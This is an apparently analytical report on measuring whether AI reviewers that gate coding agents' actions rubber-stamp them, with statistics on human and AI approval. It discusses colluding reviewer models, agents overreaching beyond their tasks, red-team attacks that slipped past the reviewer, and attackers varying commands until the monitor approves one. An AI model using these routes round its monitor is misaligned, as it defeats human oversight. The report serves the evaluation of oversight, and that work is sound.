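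A colluding reviewer already knows about the fault, so more context or a new conversation probably wouldn't stop the collusion. Review by an unrelated model might, provided that model doesn't share the colluding reviewer's aim.

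## How to measure rubber-stamping

A reviewer is rubber-stamping when its approvals hardly depend on whether the actions are good or bad. A high approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of actions if 99% were good. But if only 70% were good, a reviewer with the same approval rate would be approving nearly all the bad ones.

### Comparing bad actions with good ones

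A better measure is how much more often the reviewer blocks bad actions than good ones:

**J = recall − wrong-block rate**

Youden's J, proposed in 1950 for medical tests, is the share of bad actions that a reviewer blocks minus the share of good actions that it blocks. A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer that approves everything has a J of 0, and so does one that blocks a random tenth of all actions. A negative J means that the reviewer blocks a larger share of good actions than of bad ones. Each share is calculated within its own group of actions, so J doesn't depend on how rare bad actions are.

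*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J for choosing between AI judges because accuracy can favour the worse one. In one example, 8.3% of cases broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of these and judge B caught 57%, but B raised fewer false alarms. As a result, B had the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) even though A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

Two sets of results for Claude Code's auto mode give very different values:

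| Test | Bad actions blocked | Good actions blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmPermBench, actions the reviewer judged | 27 of 91 (29.7%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | −0.02 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | 0.83 |

The reviewer showed no ability to tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones on the deliberately ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote for AmPermBench, though the sample was small and the true J could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.12. It approved only 69% of these actions, so its approval rate would not have suggested rubber-stamping. On ordinary traffic, it approved more than 99% of actions but had a far higher J.

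The 0.83 probably makes the reviewer look better than it is, because Anthropic measured the two rates on different datasets. The bad actions were real incidents, while the good ones were everyday tool calls, many of them obviously harmless. A crude filter that blocked every force-push and mass deletion might also score well, since few everyday calls contain either. To find out whether a reviewer can tell unauthorised force-pushes from authorised ones, we have to test it on both.

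A company can't use J to decide how strict its reviewer should be, because J gives both rates equal weight. Anthropic's strict first stage has a J of 0.85 on its own, almost the same as the full system, although it blocks about 20 times as many harmless actions. J also differs from d′, which measures how well a reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones regardless of its cut-off. A reviewer that blocks 10% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 1.8 but a J of only 0.1. It behaves almost like a rubber stamp, but a stricter cut-off would help. If d′ were also near zero, a stricter cut-off would only add wrong blocks.

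### Planted faults

In a planted-fault test, evaluators insert known bad actions into the review stream and count how many the reviewer approves. They need a way to stop approved planted actions from running. Anthropic did this in a study of 1,053 paid testers by changing only the text of a permission prompt, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

The number of plants limits what a good result can prove. If the true miss rate were 1%, a reviewer would have about a 5% chance of catching 300 plants in a row (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). Catching all 300 therefore puts the miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, when a reviewer misses none of n plants, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3/n. Any misses raise the number of plants needed:

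| To show a miss rate below | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 plants | 95 | 125 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

Testers should choose the number of plants in advance, because a team that keeps adding plants until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck. They should also expect some good reviewers to fail. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 plants. The plants must be varied, since 300 copies of one command with different file names test little more than that one command.

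Planted faults are often easier to catch than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review code that describes computer chips. Each of the 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug written by a language model, and a version in which a program had changed a single operation. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) but missed the artificial one in only 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests this is because an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right. The best faults to plant are therefore the actor's own confirmed mistakes, although a company may have few of them.

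A planted fault can also turn out to be harmless. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "faulty" designs worked, and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses, and made most of the models appear to share a weakness on bugs from one source. Testers should check the labels before they see the verdicts, because checking only the misses would make the reviewer look better than it is.

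Planted faults measure only recall, so the test also needs good actions to measure how often the reviewer wrongly rejects them. In Mahmud's main test, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of faulty designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%, but GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct designs and Haiku only 1.8%. Youden's J, which is recall minus the share of correct designs rejected, is therefore 0.39 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for Haiku.

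Testers who hand planted actions directly to the reviewer measure the reviewer but not the rules that decide which actions reach it. On AmPermBench, such a test would have left out every file edit that skipped review. To test the whole gate, testers have to send planted actions through the same route as any other tool call.

### Paired cases that differ in one detail

A paired-case test shows the reviewer the same action twice, once when it is allowed and once when it isn't. For example, an agent might propose to delete the same three branches in both cases, but in one case a colleague owns the third branch. A reviewer that reacts only to the word "delete" gives the same verdict both times, so its J is zero.

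In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test from 50 scenarios. Each scenario has one operation and four sets of evidence about permission, two that allow the operation and two that forbid it. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. Three security experts independently labelled the resulting 200 cases and agreed on 186.

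The researchers tested several ways of asking the same small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, to judge 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. With a simple yes-or-no check from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software, the model rubber-stamped all 160 requests in one run, and two other runs had J values of 0.08 and 0.25. When the model had to fill in a fixed form with its findings and evidence, J was about 0.8 in all three runs. The model could therefore tell most lawful requests from forbidden ones, but it did much worse with the yes-or-no check.

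The study also shows how a broken reviewer can look strict. In one version, the model had to give its findings and evidence without software that enforced the format. The system blocked all 80 forbidden requests, an apparent recall of 100%, but it blocked 58 of them only because it couldn't read the model's answer. The same problem helped to block 70 of the 80 lawful requests. Claude Code and Codex also block an action when the review fails, so their makers should count failed reviews separately from denials.

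A reviewer can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether AI judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. They matched each faulty answer with three correct ones:

- One cites the new standard.
- One cites the old standard, but for a date before its replacement.
- One cites an old standard that a newer document has updated without replacing it.

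A judge that objects to every old document would catch the fault but also reject the second and third answers. Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason.

They also found a kind of rubber-stamping that an ordinary test could easily miss. When the judges could read both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 faults. It caught only one when the judges also received an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine. In most of the missed cases, the judge passed the answer without reporting any problem. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every fault, but a simple lookup would have done the same. Testers should therefore include cases in which a status message or an earlier check is wrong, to see whether the reviewer does more than repeat it.

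Paired cases give a poor estimate of a gate's error rates in ordinary use, because most real actions are much easier to judge. Paired cases are also hard to write. After their runs, Shah and colleagues found that documents replacing an older one repeated far more of its text than documents that only updated it, so a judge could have used the overlap as a shortcut. Jing and colleagues' test sets out the evidence of permission for the reviewer, but a reviewer of tool calls often has to infer permission from a conversation.

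### Auditing real approvals

A random audit avoids the problem of unrealistic tests. People draw a random sample of the actions that the gate approved and check whether each approval was correct. But harmful actions are so rare that the sample must be large. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the gate approves everything, an audit of 300 approvals has a 74% chance of finding no harmful actions.

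An audit of approvals alone also can't give the miss rate, because it leaves out the harmful actions that the gate blocked, so auditors have to sample blocks as well. Suppose a gate approves 100,000 actions and blocks 1,000. Auditors find three wrong approvals in a sample of 3,000, which suggests about 100 in total. They also find that 80 of 200 sampled blocks were correct, which suggests about 400 correct blocks in total. The estimated miss rate is then 100 of 500 harmful actions, or 20%. This estimate is based on only three wrong approvals, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 42%.

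Auditors can get more from the same effort by checking a larger share of risky actions, such as deletions and uploads, and weighting the results to match real traffic. They shouldn't know the AI reviewer's verdict, since an approval might make them less suspicious. More than one auditor should check each action. When two people checked 80 of the coffee-ordering conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied, they disagreed about eight, and in seven of those cases one person had overlooked a real defect.

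### Reverts, review times and empty comments

Reverts and incidents are easy to measure because companies already record them. But these records miss faults that nobody notices, and a company can't use them to find wrong blocks because a blocked action has no outcome. Even in a randomised comparison, a company would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. Vercel's trial had 671 changes that skipped human review.

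Review time and empty comments are even weaker evidence of rubber-stamping, as Vercel's figures on human reviews showed. With AI reviewers, both depend mostly on how developers configured the reviewer. OpenAI sets its code reviewer to raise only issues that are likely to matter, so it should leave many sound changes without a comment. Claude Code's first stage is equally brief whether the action is routine or disastrous.

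Testers can use reviews without comments to measure rubber-stamping if they already know which changes are faulty. If the reviewer leaves no comment on 60% of sound changes and 58% of faulty ones, faults in the code have little effect on whether it comments. If it leaves no comment on 60% of sound changes but only 5% of faulty ones, an empty review is good evidence that the code is sound.

### Regrading by another model

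A second model can regrade far more actions than people could audit. But it may miss the same errors as the reviewer, which would make the approvals look better than they are. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts each on a set of designs. Each model's verdicts were unanimous on 93% to 94% of the designs, and taking a majority vote didn't improve accuracy.

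The choice of what to regrade can introduce another bias. Anthropic used a model to grade harm in real Claude Code sessions, but only in sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, so the results couldn't include harmful actions that the pipeline missed.

A company can check the regrading model against human labels and correct for its mistakes, but it needs labels for each actor whose work the model grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested a judge on biology answers from two models. The judge's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one.

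### Estimating harm from the block rate

If a company knows a reviewer's recall and wrong-block rate, it can use the block rate to estimate how many actions were harmful. Let b be the share of reviewed actions that the gate blocks, and h the unknown share that are harmful. Every block is either a right block or a wrong one, so:

**b = h × recall + (1 − h) × wrong-block rate**

Solving for h gives:

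**h = (b − wrong-block rate) / (recall − wrong-block rate)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The correction's denominator is Youden's J.

In the Codex snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published, the reviewer blocked seven of 720 requests, or 0.97%. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Its wrong-block rate on this traffic is unknown, so we have to assume one. Anthropic's wrong-block rate on its own ordinary traffic was 0.4%. OpenAI's reviewer blocked 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, which would be its wrong-block rate if all those approvals were correct.

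With a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, the calculation is (0.0097 − 0.004) / (0.903 − 0.004), or about 0.64% of 720 requests. The results for three assumptions are:

| Assumed wrong-block rate | Harmful requests | Wrongly approved | Wrongly approved if recall were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| 0.4% | 4.6 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.9% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Raising the wrong-block rate by half a percentage point cuts the estimate of harmful requests from 4.6 to 0.6, because most of the seven blocks then count as false alarms. The number of wrong approvals depends just as heavily on recall. If the reviewer caught only half of the harmful requests in real work, it would have approved about ten times as many as estimated from its synthetic test.

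Chance adds more uncertainty, because a gate that blocked seven requests in one sample could easily block three or 14 in another. Even if the wrong-block rate were exactly 0.4% and recall exactly 90.3%, the number of harmful requests could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 13. The snapshot is only illustrative, so the calculation shows how the method works but doesn't measure harm at OpenAI.

When the block rate is lower than the assumed wrong-block rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. It estimates the uncertainty by resampling both the papers and the classifier's error rates 10,000 times. A zero means that false alarms could account for all the blocks, though there may still have been harm.

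The correction is unreliable when J is close to zero, because the formula divides by J and a small error in J then changes the result a lot. On AmPermBench, 57% of the actions the reviewer assessed were unauthorised. If a separate test had put the reviewer's recall at 28 of 91 instead of 27, with everything else unchanged, the formula would have estimated that share at 113%.

If a gate never blocks anything, including planted faults, its recall and wrong-block rate are both zero. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, and the log would look the same however much harm occurred. This happened with Zhang and colleagues' coffee-ordering gate in the batch where it flagged nothing.

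If a gate hasn't blocked any real requests, that is evidence of safety only if tests with planted faults have shown that it would probably have blocked a harmful one. For example, if a gate's recall on real dangers is 90% and it blocks none of 720 requests, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of them were harmful.

### Measuring shared errors

To measure how often two reviewers make the same mistake, testers need both verdicts on every case. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose a paired-error audit for hospitals that want an AI model to check their doctors' diagnoses. The doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the model's, the model gets the same information, and evaluators compare both with an agreed answer. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the results are:

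| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Doctor wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. Even though the correlation φ between their errors is only about 0.1, the model misses 16% of the doctor's errors, compared with the 7.5% expected if the errors were independent.

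Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if it and the doctor share more than 1.2 times as many errors as expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, showing that a model is within this limit takes a very large audit. Even a doctor and model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The audit is still a proposal, and Amoei and colleagues know of no published results from a hospital's own cases.

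The same table would work for two AI reviewers, or for an AI reviewer and a person. Neither should see the other's verdict before deciding. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the model answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first.

An audit of an actor and its reviewer needs one more step, because a gate's log contains only the actions that the actor proposed. Testers could give the actor tasks that each offer a chance to do something harmful. They would then show the reviewer the harmful action for every task, including those where the actor behaved well. If the reviewer misses 30% of the harmful actions that the actor proposed but only 10% of the others, the actor's and reviewer's errors overlap.

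### What to report about a gate

A useful report on a gate needs counts as well as percentages, and separate results for each kind of harm. It should name the reviewer's model and the version of its policy, since a change to either can alter both error rates. The table compares a minimal set of further results with the first reports on Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review:

| What to report | Anthropic, March 2026 | Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 |
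|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that skip the reviewer | Not reported | 92.8% in the snapshot |
| Number and source of bad cases, and how many the gate approved | 17% of 52 real cases, 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic ones | Synthetic cases, percentages only |
| Wrong blocks on good actions that resemble the bad ones | Ordinary traffic only | User-approved requests only |
| Reviews that failed to produce a verdict | Not reported | Not reported |
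| Blind audit of random approvals and blocks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Errors shared with the actor | Not reported | Not reported |
| Estimated harm in real traffic, with its uncertainty | Not reported | Not reported |

A company that can run only one new test should probably start by sending 300 varied pairs of bad and good actions, based on its own actor's mistakes, through the whole gate. The bad actions would show whether the gate's miss rate on such cases is below 1%, and the good ones would show how many legitimate actions it blocks to achieve that rate.

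## Is the AI reviewer better than the person it replaces?

An AI reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions, as Anthropic's did in March, still makes a gate safer if the person it replaces would have missed more. Anthropic made the fullest case for replacement in August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The case has three premises:

1. People approve permission requests by habit, so manual approval gives little protection.
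2. The AI reviewer blocks more dangerous actions than people do.
3. In real use, sessions with the AI reviewer contain less serious harm.

### How closely people read permission prompts

Most requests are harmless, so the approval rates of 93% to 97% in Claude Code and Kiro don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore compares permission requests with plans, which Claude can present for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests.

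The comparison shows that users don't accept everything Claude proposes, but it doesn't show that they should reject more commands. In Anthropic's guide, users turn down a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them tell Claude what to change. A user might choose it to ask for a smaller first step, whereas Claude's request to run the tests leaves little to improve.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence of what they usually do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

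Developers who closely reviewed most or all of their agents' code weren't much more careful about approving actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who often did this was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more prompts without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

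The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample doesn't represent developers in general. Some of these approvals may also be reasonable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people check an agent's work depends on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Many people therefore seem to read selectively, which fails when a dangerous command looks routine.

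Some prompts also give a careful reader too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A few had both problems. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Claude Code's reviewer can judge the script if the agent wrote it during the session, whereas a person would have to open the file.

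### One dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested the second premise by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew only that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

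The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode alone blocked 800 and the person alone blocked six, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. If people's verdicts had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Requiring approval from both would have lowered the share of commands missed only slightly, from 11.0% with auto mode alone to 10.4%.

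Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only ten, nearly all of auto mode's misses could have come from one of them, and the 89% would be weak evidence about other dangers.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's didn't change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but people who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Claude Code users in general refuse 3% of prompts, so testers with a 5% catch rate were approving clearly dangerous commands almost as readily as users approve prompts in general.

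The testers didn't own the code, so they lost nothing if they approved the deletion of a database. People protecting their own work might look harder, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. Higher stakes also don't reliably make people more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

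A more serious limitation is that Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which are easy to recognise without knowing what the user wanted. That knowledge is the user's main advantage over any reviewer. On AmPermBench's ambiguous requests, auto mode missed most of the unauthorised actions it judged. The user who made such a request would know which job or branch they meant and might have done much better, but Ji and colleagues didn't test people. Anthropic's experiment therefore supports the second premise for blatant dangers but leaves it open for overeager actions.

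### People who blocked more than half

People did far better in an independent experiment with simpler decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who decided on every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. However, they had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task.

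For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the actions first and could allow them or refer them to the person. It referred ten, including all seven that went too far, and people then approved 46.1% of the overreach. If the model had blocked those ten actions instead of referring them, no overreach would have run, but three of the 11 actions the task needed wouldn't have run either. This was one set of 18 verdicts, so it is weak evidence about the model's general ability.

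The second group saw ten prompts instead of 18 but was no stricter, blocking 53.9% of the overreach. This result is discouraging for gates such as Kiro's, which refer uncertain cases to the user, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. At Vercel, a lighter load also hardly changed how often people rubber-stamped high-risk code.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked 39.6% of overreach, the least of any group, because its members chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests.

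Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Among the people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts this as overreach because the call wasn't part of the task. But when a user is asked about an extra step and agrees to it, the step becomes authorised. A model that approves the same call can only guess whether the user would agree. Counting every user's approval of an extra step as a miss makes people look like worse reviewers than they are.

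### Harm in real sessions

To test the third premise, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, at a severity of 7 or more, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

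The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions might well be flagged more often because they tend to run longer. Longer sessions also leave more time for real harm to occur, so the bias could go in either direction.

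Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode wasn't yet the default. In March, Anthropic had advised them not to replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode. Anyone who followed that advice kept manual approval for production systems, where an error can easily reach a severity of 7. That choice alone could produce a gap like the one Anthropic found.

Users' allow rules may also explain some of the gap. These rules let actions run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of them. A harmful action in a "manual" session may have run under such a rule, without anyone being asked to approve it. If so, suspending the rules helped, but the session isn't evidence that the AI reviewer had better judgement than a person.

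The grading adds doubt, because the grader may miss the same problems the reviewer misses. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model, compare its grades with human ones or say how many sessions it graded. The result is consistent with the third premise, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with testers.

### Attack tests with no people in them

Anthropic also cites two sets of outside tests. In the first, Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered general failures, data theft and threats to safety. Apollo shared the attacks that succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

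The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. Across both these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic implemented Apollo's recommendations but gives no miss rates. It describes the work as a pilot meant to develop a method for testing such reviewers.

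The second set is the prompt injection comparison that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It provides almost no evidence about auto mode's reviewer, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with permission checks off.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that isn't in the results. An attacker who tuned them against the current models and reviewer might do better. Willison (2026) reported in late August that an outside researcher had since found a successful attack on auto mode.

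Neither set of tests included a human approver. Anthropic's statement that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure is therefore based on two comparisons, one involving the paid testers and the other the flagged sessions.

### A tired clicker is a low bar

Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. A company could try to improve a person's reviews before replacing them with an AI's.

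Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts help. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, which looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests:

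| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

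More information seems to have helped a lot, though the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a programmer has in ordinary work. The statements of the combined effect were also always correct, but in a separate test, the software meant to produce them missed about 11% of violations.

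Reading 100 of these prompts at 33 seconds each would take about 55 minutes, and few programmers would spend that long on requests that are nearly all harmless. Detailed prompts are more practical for the few actions that a rule or an AI reviewer refers to a person.

A careful user should compare the AI reviewer with their own judgement, but a company setting a default has to compare it with what all its users do. Suppose everyone who reads prompts catches 90% of harmful actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed, so if harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, only 67.5% are caught overall. A reviewer that catches 83% would do better if everyone used it. But people who already bypass prompts may keep that setting. The new default would then give them no extra protection and would mainly affect the people who were reading prompts.

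### Who ran the tests

Anthropic designed the tester study, selected and graded the real sessions, and paid for the prompt injection test. Apollo's pilot was a joint project with Anthropic. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

Bias in the tester study seems unlikely to account for a gap of 13.6% to 89%. Anthropic has also published unfavourable results, including the 17% miss rate. The larger risk is that a company tests the dangers its product handles well. Auto mode did far worse on cases that Ji and colleagues chose to be difficult, and nobody outside Anthropic has compared auto mode with developers working on their own code.

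### The same mistake for every user

Unlike people, who make different mistakes, an AI reviewer may make the same mistake for every user. Suppose a malicious command reaches 1,000 users. If each user has a 13.6% chance of refusing it, about 864 will run it, and one of the 136 who refuse might warn the others. A model that blocks 89% of such commands and gives every user the same verdict would probably protect all 1,000, but there is an 11% chance that it would approve the command for all of them, and no refusal would alert anyone.

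On average, the model would let through 110 commands instead of 864, so it is still the better choice by that measure. Real verdicts also vary with the conversation, so a unanimous failure is less likely. But attackers choose their commands deliberately. They can try variations on their own copy of the product until the reviewer approves one, then use it against other people. The same weakness could also affect several products, since Kiro's reviewer currently uses an Anthropic model too, according to Giri and Raina.

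A shared reviewer has the advantage that one repair can reach every user, while a warning about careless clicking changes few habits. After Apollo's pilot, Anthropic could strengthen the reviewer for everyone at once. But the new version missed some attacks that the old one had caught, 2% of the total, so a repair can also spread a new weakness.

### Who answers for an approval

Some decisions need a human reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. If an agent deletes a colleague's work, somebody should have to explain why the agent had permission, and a model can't take responsibility the way an employee can.

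Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that the person makes the decision, though. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The experts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half still rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their explanations of their choices.

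The trial shows that a person can sincerely take responsibility for a decision that an agent largely settled. The experts weren't approving commands, though, and both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error. Still, a company that has a person sign approvals may have someone to blame even if that person never judged the actions independently.

A person can instead be accountable for turning the AI reviewer on, for what its policy allows and for which actions still need human approval. These decisions are few enough to make carefully, but the user is still responsible for individual actions they never saw.

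Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It warns in its current documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. But most interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, so people who work on production infrastructure have to change a setting to follow the advice. They can switch to manual approval, or write an ask rule for particular commands, such as the one that deploys a new version. With an ask rule, Claude Code stops for a person at those commands and the AI reviewer handles the rest.
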